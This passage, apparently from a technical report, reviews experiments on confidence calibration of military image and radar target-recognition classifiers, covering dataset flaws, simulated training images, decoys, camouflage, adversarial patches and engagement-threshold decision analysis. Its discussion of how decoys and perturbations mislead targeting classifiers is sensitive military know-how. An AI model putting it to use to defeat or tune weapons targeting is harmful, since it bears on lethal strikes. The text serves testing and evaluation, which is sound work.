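The design of these experiments is more applicable to military classifiers than their numerical results are. Testers can fit any recalibration on clean images from the actual sensor, freeze the classifier, and then measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at levels of blur, noise and cloud recorded on real flights. They should measure this gap separately for each label that matters and for predictions above the intended engagement threshold. The test would show roughly how bad conditions can get before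 the reported confidence stops being usable, and the buyer could write that limit into the operating instructions.

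## Laboratory experiments with radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image by combining the echoes that a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft or satellite, receives along its path. It works at night and through cloud. The brightness of each pixel shows how much of the radar's energy came back from that spot, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it.

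### Why one vehicle has many radar images

The bright points come mainly from flat metal surfaces and corners where surfaces meet. A flat surface sends a strong echo back only when it faces the radar, so turning the vehicle a few degrees can remove some points and create others. Two angles describe the view: the azimuth, which is the horizontal direction from the vehicle to the radar, and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar beam points down at the vehicle.

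A vehicle's shape also changes when crews turn the turret, open hatches, or add or remove fuel drums and side skirts. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, measured the effect of such differences by training networks on one T-72 tank and testing them on others. Average accuracy was 93 percent on new images of the same tank and 72 percent on different T-72s. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, it fell from 80 to 68 percent.

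The ground affects the image too, because some pulses bounce between the soil and the hull before they return. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) adds the radar's frequency, bandwidth and noise to these factors. Covering every combination of 360 azimuths, three depression angles, eight turret positions and four kinds of ground would take 34,560 images of one vehicle. To collect them, someone has to obtain the vehicle, park it in a known place and fly the right radar past it many times. That is expensive for an old tank and may be impossible for an adversary's newest missile launcher.

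### MSTAR

Most published work therefore relies on one public collection from the 1990s, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Its standard version has ten classes, including two tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, but no missile launcher. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list the commonly used images vehicle by vehicle, which gives these totals:

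| Depression angle | Individual vehicles | Images | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 14 | 3,671 | Training |
| 15° | 14 | 3,203 | Standard test |
| 30° | 3 | 863 | Harder test |
| 45° | 3 | 878 | Harder test |

Networks now score about 99 percent on the standard test, but the test images are very similar to the training images. Both sets show the same 14 vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same spots in the field, from nearly identical azimuths and at depression angles only two degrees apart.

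The collection has many images but few vehicles, and eight of its ten classes contain only one vehicle. All 274 test images of the ZIL-131 truck show the same truck, which also appears in the training images from almost every side. The test images can show whether the network's confidence is calibrated for that truck in that field, but they provide hardly any evidence about other ZIL-131s.

### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

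Since each vehicle stood in the same place for training and testing, a network can use the surrounding grass to identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces warnings about this back to 2004 and repeats the test with a modern network. Blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on those frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

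The vehicle alone is also enough for classification, since a network trained and tested without the background scored 98.5 percent. But a network trained on images with both vehicle and background may come to depend on both. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, removing the background from the test images cut a classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent. Part of that drop may have come from the blanked area, which was not in the training images.

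Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured dependence on the background without retraining. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, and replaced these regions with noise in every combination. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the true class's logit when that region is restored. The background accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution in eight networks. This share was highest in the network with the best test accuracy, so accuracy on MSTAR does not reveal the problem.

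One cause is that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differs between classes but is similar in the training and test images of each class. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on the background, though the larger ones still used its texture.

This dependence on the background can inflate confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a network must classify an image of a launcher as either launcher or truck, and the vehicle's own features add 1 to the logit for launcher, which alone would give a confidence of 0.73. If the familiar field adds another 4, the network reports "launcher, 0.99" and is right. In a new field whose grass resembles the ground around the training trucks, the background might instead subtract 4, and the network would report "truck, 0.95" for the same launcher.

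### New scenes and angles

ATRNet-STAR is a newer and much larger collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes at four depression angles. One of its official tests uses two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. Shaya obtained these accuracies, where guessing would give 2.5 percent:

| What the network sees | Held-back images from training scenes | New scenes |
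|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background, which suggests that the background was misleading it. Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8 percent on whole images in the new scenes. When the vehicle was removed, SARATR-X beat the ordinary network by 6 percentage points on MSTAR and by 4 on ATRNet-STAR's standard test.

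That standard test divides the images at random, so near-duplicates taken from neighbouring azimuths can end up on both sides of the split. A larger dataset does not fix this flaw by itself.

Shaya also varied the depression angle while keeping the number of training images fixed at 230 per class. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Adding training angles did not help unless they were closer to the test angle.

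In a further experiment, most classes had training images at the test angle but a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few classes was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no class had training images at that angle. The network assigned most vehicles in those few classes to classes that did have training images at the test angle. A military library is likely to have the same imbalance, with many truck images from every angle and launcher images from only a few. Adding truck images could then make the network more likely to classify a launcher as a truck.

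These are accuracy results, and there do not seem to be published calibration results for ATRNet-STAR yet. If a classifier calibrated on the training scenes kept its average confidence of about 0.97 in the new scenes, that confidence would be 0.74 too high. Confidence probably falls somewhat in the new scenes, but the accuracies cannot show by how much. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists uncertainty estimation as future work because confidence and accuracy do not match.

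### Calibration results on MSTAR

In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) trained three networks on MSTAR and reported their accuracy, expected and maximum calibration error, log loss and Brier score.

Their description of the data must contain an error. They write that they trained on 3,671 images at 15° and tested on 3,502 images at 17° and 30°, but 3,671 is the number of images at 17°, and the commonly used images at 17° and 30° add up to 4,534. The three networks' accuracies of 97.92, 92.83 and 76.44 percent do fit a test set of 3,502 images, since they correspond to 3,429, 3,251 and 2,677 correct labels. No whole number of correct labels out of the standard 3,203 images gives any of these percentages.

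The test set probably contained 3,502 images and was not the standard one. The most likely explanation is that Lee and Kim swapped 15° and 17° in the text, trained on the usual 17° images, and tested on a mixture that included some at 30°. Images at 30° differ from the training images by 13 degrees, while those at 15° differ by only two, so without knowing the share at 30°, nobody can tell how large a shift the calibration results represent.

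The first experiment compared standard recalibration methods on networks trained with 100, 50, 25 and 10 percent of the images. Temperature scaling worked best overall. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the share of correct predictions, gave little improvement or made calibration worse. The same was true of Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), which averages over many ways of dividing the confidences into bins.

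BBQ was extremely sensitive to its prior, which acts like imaginary labelled cases added to every bin. If a bin has eight real images, none from a given class, adding one imaginary member of the class and one non-member gives the class a probability of (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.10. Adding only a tenth of a member gives about 0.01. With ten classes and few images per bin, the larger prior can greatly reduce confidence in the correct class. In the 10 percent experiment, reducing the number of imaginary class members from 1 to 0.1 lowered the ECE from 0.300 to 0.062.

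Lee and Kim saw this improvement in the test results. A developer who chose the prior from those results would be fitting the correction to the test. Lee and Kim dropped BBQ because it was too inconsistent and used temperature scaling as the baseline for their own method.

That method trains a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new case from similar earlier cases and attaches a margin of uncertainty. The value it predicts is the difference between correctness (1 or 0) and reported confidence, based on signals from all the network's layers. The table gives the version that averages those signals within each layer:

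| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Original ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 100% | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| AConvNet | 98.6% | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085 |

The three networks had almost the same validation accuracy, but the ECE of the worst was 17 times that of the best. The AConvNet result also depended on when training stopped. Its test accuracy fell from 93.3 percent to 76.4 percent in the last epoch (one pass through the training images), a drop that its near-perfect validation accuracy did not reveal. Its ECE would probably have been much lower one epoch earlier.

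Temperature scaling doubled the ConvNet's ECE because the network made no errors on the validation images. Overconfidence therefore carried no penalty, and the fitting procedure kept lowering the temperature until it reached 0.031, which multiplies every logit by about 32. The new ECE of 0.0209 is almost exactly the ConvNet's error rate of 2.08 percent, as we would expect if the network now reported nearly every label with complete certainty.

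If a classifier makes no errors on its recalibration set, the set cannot show how often its confident labels are wrong. This is likely with MSTAR if developers draw validation images at random from the training collection, because most of those images will have a near-duplicate, taken about one degree away, among the images the network learned from. Holding back whole vehicles would be better, but eight of the classes have only one vehicle.

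The Gaussian process roughly halved the AConvNet's ECE, a substantial gain. On the ConvNet, the improvement from 0.0105 to 0.0080 equals about nine labels out of 3,502, too few to mean much when the images show only 14 vehicles. Taking the maximum signal in each layer instead of the average raised the ConvNet's ECE to 0.014. Lee and Kim rightly object that simpler Gaussian-process corrections require a choice of layer that can only be based on the test labels, but their own method requires a similar choice between average and maximum. On ResNet-18, the maximum gave the lower ECE, but both versions increased the gap in the worst bin from 0.31 to more than 0.9.

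The ConvNet's ECE of 0.011 before correction shows that a radar classifier can be well calibrated without it when the vehicles and the field are familiar. However, Lee and Kim did not report calibration by class or for only high-confidence predictions, so even among those 14 vehicles, the ConvNet could be overconfident about one label despite its low ECE.

### Bayesian networks and unfamiliar images

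A Bayesian neural network stores a range of plausible values for each of its weights instead of a single value. To label an image, the program draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the softmax values. Where the training data left the weights uncertain, the networks should disagree, which lowers the average confidence and increases the spread of the softmax values.

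In *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), researchers at the University of Pretoria, South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research and the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared a Bayesian network with an ordinary one on MSTAR. The Bayesian network was 93.1 percent accurate and the ordinary one 96.8 percent. The researchers also ran both networks on one familiar image and one unlike the training data. On the unfamiliar image, the ordinary network was overconfident, while the Bayesian network spread its probability over several classes and showed a larger average uncertainty. The 2021 Pretoria dissertation behind the paper, *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, reaches the same conclusion.

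Two images can illustrate overconfidence, but they are too few to measure calibration. On the familiar image, the ordinary network put all its confidence in one class, which may be nearly justified for a network that is right 97 percent of the time. The Bayesian network's lower confidence might be better calibrated or too low. An ECE for each network on familiar and unfamiliar images would have shown which network was better calibrated.

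The paper's uncertainty maps have a related problem. The researchers moved a window across four larger radar scenes and coloured each spot by how much the sampled networks disagreed about it. Disagreement was highest over the targets. In the paper's examples, the sampled networks always disagreed most about the probability of the class the network reported, probably because a class whose probability stays near zero in every sample has little room to vary. An operator who took a bright spot to mean "probably wrong" would therefore distrust many correct detections.

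They also retrained the network on its own confident mistakes from the new scenes. Recall, the share of targets found, improved by 11.8 percent, and the false positive rate fell by 7.08 percent. Retraining on randomly chosen samples reduced false positives further but improved recall less. Both approaches require labelled images from the new conditions.

The detector's training data may have contributed to its mistakes. The target examples came from MSTAR, but the background examples came from the new scenes, which a different radar had recorded. A network could separate the two groups partly by differences between the radars, without learning what a vehicle looks like.

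### Training on simulated images

Simulation can supply images of vehicles that no friendly radar has measured. A program calculates how radar waves would reflect from a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and produces an image with a known label. But a network trained on these images has to work on measured ones.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) is the public collection for studying this gap. It pairs each measured image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. Five of its ten classes are also in MSTAR. The azimuths run only from 10° to 80°, which leaves out the direct front, side and rear views. Networks trained on the simulated half have reached almost 95 percent accuracy on the measured half.

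SAMPLE's creators matched the simulations to the measurements unusually closely. They modelled the actual vehicles in the field, adjusted the details using notes and photographs, and shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart. A user in the field could not align images this way, because finding the right counterpart requires knowing what the vehicle is. When Camus and colleagues undid the shifts in 2022 and added other T-72s and BMP-2s to the test, the best accuracy fell to 49 percent. Randomly shifting the training images raised it to 66 percent.

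They then built a less favourable training set with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. They used vehicle models from the internet, some with the wrong turret angle or missing equipment, and tested the trained networks on measured MSTAR images from all azimuths. The methods that had done well on SAMPLE reached at most 54 percent accuracy, even with random shifts. Accuracy rose to 75 percent when they randomly varied the ground brightness, noise and resolution during training and added adversarial training, which exposes the network to small changes chosen to mislead it.

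Later work improved the simulated images. MOCEM searches a vehicle model for standard reflecting shapes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo from a formula. A newer simulator, Salsa, traces individual rays as they bounce off the model, in this case up to five times. Camus and colleagues compared the two in 2025 using the same vehicle models, and an August 2026 follow-up, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, concentrated on the ground:

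| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM, 2022 | 75% |
| MOCEM, 2025 | 81% |
| Salsa, 2025 | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together, 2025 | 88% |
| Salsa without echoes between vehicle and ground, 2026 | 78% |
| Salsa with flat ground, 2026 | 79% |
| Salsa with one rough surface, 2026 | 82% to 86% |
| Salsa with nine rough surfaces, 2026 | 87% |

Salsa can produce 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, so the remaining obstacle is the images' realism, not their number. Training on all nine surfaces avoids having to choose the best one, which would require measured images from the area of operations. The MSTAR test cannot measure how well this works on varied ground because its vehicles apparently all stood in one field. On simulated test images, networks trained on one surface lost about 4 percentage points when the ground changed.

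All three papers report accuracy but not calibration, and it is hard to guess whether the networks' confidence would be too high or too low. In 2022, Camus and colleagues found that training converged well even for networks that later failed on measured images, so a developer who checked only simulated data would have missed the problem. Confidences fitted to simulated data could be far too high on measured images. The 2026 method, however, averages the outputs of five networks over 20 shifted copies of each image, and averaging tends to lower confidence.

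The 2025 results show that a single overall confidence would be misleading. The network trained on the combined set was 87.9 percent accurate, but it labelled 20.4 percent of the T-72 images as T-62, an older tank of similar size. The standard test has 582 images of T-72s and 273 of T-62s. The network labelled about 119 of the T-72s and about 223 of the T-62s as "T-62", so at least a third of the "T-62" labels were wrong. If those labels had an average confidence of 0.88, they would be overconfident by at least 0.23. Treating the two tanks as one class raises accuracy to 92.1 percent, so a user who needs to know only whether the object is a tank would not notice the problem.

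Camus and colleagues also mention a blind trial in the 2025 paper. The team that simulated the images and trained the networks had never seen the measured test set, which came from a different radar and showed different vehicles. Accuracy was similar to that on MSTAR. This is better evidence than another MSTAR score, because the team could not have adjusted its simulations to the test. The networks must have produced a confidence with every label, so the same test could have measured calibration with almost no extra work.

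## Experiments with decoys, camouflage and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular population of cases, and in war the opponent chooses many of those cases. Fog and new terrain also change the population, but an opponent can change it deliberately by waiting until the classifier is in service, learning which objects it mislabels with high confidence, and deploying more of them.

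Suppose a classifier reports "launcher, 0.95" for 90 of 100 launchers and for 5 trucks. About 95 percent of those labels are right, so the confidence is calibrated. The opponent then sets out 100 decoys, and the classifier gives 60 of them the same label. Now only 90 of the 155 objects with that label, or 58 percent, are launchers. The network has not changed, and the earlier test was correct for a population without decoys.

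How far the share falls depends on the number of decoys. If the classifier gives this label to a share h of launchers and a share d of decoys, and there are r decoys per launcher, then, leaving out the trucks,

share correct = h / (h + r × d)

With h = 0.9 and d = 0.6, this gives:

| Decoys per launcher | Share of "launcher, 0.95" labels that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 33% |
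| 10 | 13% |

Camouflage makes this worse. If nets over the real launchers cut h from 0.9 to 0.3, one decoy per launcher is enough to lower the share to 33 percent.

The earlier correction for prevalence does not help because it assumes that the other vehicles, as a group, look the same as they did in the test. A new correction would need the value of r, which the opponent controls and has good reason to hide. In the extreme case, where a decoy produces exactly the same image as a launcher, the correct confidence is the launchers' share of all objects that produce that image, and the classifier cannot determine that share from the image.

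### Dummy vehicles

Armies have long used dummy vehicles, but no one seems to have published measurements of a neural network's confidence on them, so the 60 percent in the example is invented. The nearest benchmark result comes from Hein and colleagues, whose ordinary network gave high confidence on photographs of classrooms, even though these resembled none of its classes. A network's confidence could well be higher on a dummy launcher, which is built to resemble one of its classes.

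It could also be lower, because a cheap dummy may lack the heat or the radar echoes of a real vehicle. For the same reason, a test with one sensor is weak evidence about another. The experiment would be fairly simple. Testers would park dummies among real vehicles, fly the sensor over them, and record every label and confidence. Dummies are also much easier to obtain than an adversary's launchers.

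### Camouflage

Researchers have good measurements of the errors that camouflage causes, but not of its effect on confidence. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 web photographs of seven of those types under real camouflage. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for how well the detector finds vehicles, places boxes around them and names them.

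| Images used for training | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plus images with black bars across them | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Plus images with AI-generated camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| The same, with a generator tuned on real camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

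Generated camouflage recovered 44 percent of the loss without hurting performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. The main drawback was the labour of inspecting the generated images and discarding those with errors such as a missing gun barrel. The benefit depended on the kind of camouflage. The generator drew foliage and nets convincingly but not multi-spectral camouflage, on which the detector's score fell by 4.5 points. That drop could be due to chance, since the score's standard deviation across three training runs was 4.6 points.

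The mAP scores do not show whether the detector was overconfident, because they depend on how the detections rank by confidence. Halving every confidence would leave the scores unchanged. Stein and colleagues note that the vehicles generally remained clearly visible and that the difficulty was telling similar types apart. This suggests that the detector often reported the wrong type instead of missing the vehicle. A wrong type reported with a confidence of 0.95 could lead to an attack, while one at 0.4 might do no harm. The detector gives a confidence for every detection, so its existing output would be enough to draw a reliability diagram.

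A calibration check can also fail to reveal that camouflage is hiding launchers. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 1,950 vehicles "truck", and camouflage then causes it to give 50 launchers the same label. The share of "truck" labels that are correct falls only from 100% to 97.5%. A test with camouflage should therefore count how many launchers the classifier finds as well as check its confidence.

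### Printed patterns seen from the air

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a network err. On vehicles it is usually a printed patch. Researchers typically start by pasting the patch into image files, which is a digital attack, and only some then print it and photograph it on a real object.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes a test with three cars, filmed from a tenth-floor window and from a drone. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues had a drone follow a Jeep around a property in the California desert. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera photographed two die-cast model vehicles from distances chosen to imitate a drone's view.

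| Test | Digital result | Printed result |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, 2021 | Detection scores fell by 71% to 88% (22% to 51% with random patterns) | Average scores were 20% to 75% of those without patches |
| Jeep, 2022 | The best detector's mAP fell from 71 to 2 with a large patch | The patches worked in no drone frame |
| Model vehicles, 2026 | Detectors lost 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had found (1% to 5% with a control decal) | The detector lost the vehicle in 0 of 21 pairs of photographs |

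Results with printed patches disagree, which may be partly due to distance. The 2021 team filmed from 40 and 60 metres, whereas most of the desert footage came from about 120 metres. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that their patches failed because the attack was very sensitive to scale. Their detectors were also poorly suited to the desert scenes, and one misclassified the Jeep as a haul truck. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of attack failed against a few detectors, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors.

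The result of 0 in 21 is weak evidence too. Shrestha and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 13 percent on the success rate, which doesn't exclude the 12 percent they cite from simulation. The 21 pairs show only two models in seven poses, and the bound rises to 35 percent if each pose counts as one independent case. The researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

Newer papers have added more digital than physical evidence. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report digital patches that cut a detector's scores by up to 86 percent. Their table of results for printed patches repeats the 2021 figures, credited to an earlier study, so it is not a second field test. In those figures, the patch placement that worked best digitally did not work best in print, so testers cannot rely on digital results to choose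 which deceptions to build. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed by image editing also works in the physical world, but the method does not model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, materials or changes in viewpoint.

The scores in these tests mainly show how strongly a detector responds to a vehicle, and the patches usually lowered them. In a few simulated examples where a decal hid a vehicle, Shrestha and colleagues found that the score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the detection threshold. The detector was underconfident because the vehicle was still there, and this kind of error can hide a target but does not create a confident false one. The desert patches acted more like decoys in digital images and close-up phone photographs, where they produced false detections, but they did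 not do so when viewed from the drone.

The 2026 test included control decals, and Shrestha and colleagues estimate that between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures came from the presence of an object on the vehicle, regardless of its pattern. A tester who omitted such a control would blame a sophisticated attack for failures that a tarpaulin might cause. Those failures would be worse for a buyer than ones that require an attack, because ordinary cargo could lower the detector's confidence without an opponent's involvement.

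### Altered radar images

The evidence for radar is entirely simulated. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) state in *SAIPAS* that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR classifier. In their simulation, metal reflectors on and near a vehicle caused one network to mislabel it 69 percent of the time. The simulated attacker knew the network but not the radar's viewing angle.

In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), Ye, Kannan and colleagues tested three networks on MSTAR images. Accuracy was 97 to 98 percent on unaltered images, 38 to 48 percent under the weakest attack and 8 to 17 percent under the strongest. The attack method, from *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), changes pixels to imitate the echoes of objects attached to a vehicle. Real objects would have to produce those echoes whatever direction the radar approached from.

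An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested small digital changes to images from SAMPLE, the collection of paired simulated and measured radar images. The best average success rate against eleven classifiers was about 80 percent when the attacker had measured images and about 40 percent when the attacker had only simulated ones. Keeping the training images secret therefore helps, but a 40 percent success rate is still high.

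### How confident are the wrong labels?

Those radar figures include wrong labels at any confidence. An attack just strong enough to change the label may leave the network's confidence near 0.5, and an engagement threshold of 0.95 would then reject the classification. A stronger attack may raise confidence in the wrong label above the threshold. A success rate of 69 percent doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so testers should also report the share of attacked images that receive a wrong label above the threshold.

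*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) directly measured the confidence of a standard text classifier, which averaged 97 percent on clean inputs and 86 percent on attacked ones. If a radar network also averaged 86 percent confidence under attack while its accuracy fell to 8 percent, its confidence would be 78 percentage points too high. Radar images differ greatly from text, so this comparison is only a reason to measure confidence on attacked radar images, not an estimate of what testers would find.

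An attacker can also damage calibration without changing any label. Suppose a classifier assigns 100 labels, each with a confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are right. An attacker who lowers the confidence of the right labels to 0.70 and raises that of the wrong ones to 0.95 leaves the accuracy at 80 percent, but the expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.43.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) tested digital attacks on the confidence of image networks, including some that only raise or only lower it. The attacks seriously distorted confidence after a few queries, which are trials where the attacker sees the network's output. Existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations against them.

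An opponent in the field would rarely see a military classifier's output, so these digital results probably overstate the danger. However, the opponent may not need such precise control. Lowering the classifier's confidence that an object is a launcher from 0.96 to 0.90 would put it below an engagement threshold of 0.95, even though the label is still correct. The printed patches that worked in 2021 similarly lowered detection scores.

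### Detecting deception and what it costs

One defence is to flag suspicious images and send them to a person. Ye and colleagues, supported by the US Army Research Laboratory, used Bayesian neural networks and flagged an image when sampled versions of the network disagreed strongly. Across three networks and three attack strengths, the method caught 81 to 92 percent of attacked images while raising false alarms on 20 percent of clean ones. With false alarms limited to 10 percent, it caught 66 to 86 percent.

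Half the images in each test were attacked, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If only 1 in 100 images were attacked, a set of 10,000 would contain 100 attacked images and 9,900 clean ones. The method would catch 81 to 92 of the attacked images but also flag 1,980 clean ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

| False alarm rate | Genuine alarms if half of images are attacked | If 1 in 100 is attacked | If 1 in 1,000 is attacked |
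|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80–82% | about 4% | 0.4–0.5% |
| 10% | 87–90% | 6–8% | 0.7–0.9% |

Analysts who find that 24 of every 25 alarms are false will probably start to ignore them. The method still provides some information, because an image without an alarm is safer to rely on. If 1 in 100 images is attacked and the false alarm rate is 20 percent, the chance that an unflagged image is attacked is between 0.1 and 0.24 percent, compared with 1 percent before screening. However, a weapon or operator that does not act on flagged images will also fail to act on a fifth of the clean ones.

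The false alarm rate would probably be higher in the field. The clean images came from MSTAR, whose test images closely resemble its training images, and a new landscape could make the sampled networks disagree without any attack. The attack predates the detector, so it wasn't designed to keep disagreement low. An opponent who knew about the detector might design one that does, and the classifier could then report high confidence on the attacked images that the detector missed.

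*Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes combining visible and infrared images, because a vehicle covered with a printed pattern still gives off heat. This requires a second camera whose images line up with those of the first, and an opponent may hide the heat as well.

*Segment and Recover* describes a defence against printed patches that gives an alarm when it finds signs of an object where the object detector has reported none. Raising the object detector's confidence threshold removes some of its reports, so the defence gives more false alarms on clean images. A force that raises the threshold to avoid attacking the wrong objects would therefore have to accept more false alarms.

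Mathematical guarantees remove the need to guess which attack an opponent will use. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) takes classifiers for which one can prove how far an attacker could move each confidence, and combines these limits into an upper bound on the calibration error under attack. Such proofs usually cover only pixel changes up to a fixed size. They do not cover a camouflage net, which changes the pixels far more, or a decoy, which is a different object.

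### Testing against a named set of deceptions

A buyer could reply that a requirement can name certain decoys, nets and patterns instead of covering every trick, and that the developer can show the classifier's confidence stays calibrated against them. This answers part of the objection, because naming a set again fixes the population of inputs and makes the claim testable.

Testers should report how often each kind of decoy receives the launcher label above the threshold, not only the share of labels that are correct in one mixture of decoys and launchers. With that rate and the same rate for real launchers, a commander can use the formula at the start of this section to calculate the share correct for any number of decoys. Suppose 90 percent of launchers receive "launcher, 0.95" and there is one decoy per launcher. To keep 95 percent of these labels correct, the classifier may give that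 label to at most 4.7 percent of the decoys. Confirming this takes 62 independent decoys without an error, so 62 video frames of one inflatable launcher would not be enough. With three decoys per launcher, the limit falls to 1.6 percent and testers need 189 independent decoys.

Testers should also judge the classifier by its worst result rather than its average. If it labels three kinds of decoy as launchers 2, 2 and 60 percent of the time, the average is 21 percent, but a well-informed opponent will use only the third kind. Averages make more sense for weather, which does not depend on the classifier's weaknesses.

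A deception that nobody listed is a harder problem, and the camouflage experiment gives mixed evidence on whether preparing for one deception protects against another. Training with unrealistic black bars raised the score on real foliage and netting, so some of the benefit carried over. But on multi-spectral camouflage, neither the bars nor the untuned generator improved the score. It rose only after Stein and colleagues tuned the generator on real examples of that camouflage. The score then went from 75.4 to 76.5, or to 79.8 when generated images made up half the training data. A developer who knows the full list of deceptions can also train on it, and the test then measures preparation for the list more than resistance to deception in general.

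Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some deceptions secret and choosing others after the developer has frozen the classifier. A red team, a group that plays the opponent, can do this repeatedly. The US defence research agency DARPA set up its SABER program to build such a team for AI-enabled battlefield systems. To produce evidence about calibration, a red team would have to record the classifier's confidence in every label as well as whether each deception worked. If the team failed to deceive the classifier, that would be evidence only about the methods it tried. But a single decoy that the classifier reliably labelled a launcher with 0.95 confidence would refute a general claim that its confidence stays calibrated under deception.

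## Decision analysis: calibration where the choice to engage is made

An operator who sees "launcher, 0.97" on a screen can strike or hold fire, and either choice may be a mistake. Decision analysis compares their expected costs. Let p be the probability that the object is a launcher, C_wrong the cost of striking a protected object such as a civilian truck, and C_missed the cost of sparing a real launcher. If correct choices cost nothing and everything that isn't a launcher is protected, then

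expected cost of striking = (1 − p) × C_wrong

expected cost of holding fire = p × C_missed

Striking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for engaging is 0.99. At 19 to 1 it is 0.95, and at 1 to 1 it is 0.5. Conversely, setting the threshold at 0.95 implies that a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, even if the designers picked 0.95 because it sounded cautious. Doctors reason the same way about treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) explains that treating patients whose risk of a disease is 5 percent or more implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

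*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best threshold equals the relative cost of the errors only if the model is calibrated. For a miscalibrated model, the best threshold is at a different reported confidence, and finding it amounts to recalibrating. The calibration must also hold in the area of operations, so confidence calibrated on a balanced test collection must first be corrected for prevalence.

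Operators can often take a second look, which changes the threshold. Suppose a second look would settle what the object is, but the delay carries an expected loss equal to 0.2 of a missed launcher, because the launcher might fire or drive away. If the loss is 99 for a mistaken strike and 1 for a missed launcher, striking at once is better than looking again only when 99 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2, where p is the probability that the object is a launcher. This means p must exceed 0.998. When p is below 0.2, it is better to leave the object alone. Between 0.2 and 0.998, a second look is best, even above 0.99, where a simple threshold of 0.99 would have led to a strike.

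### A small calibration error with large consequences

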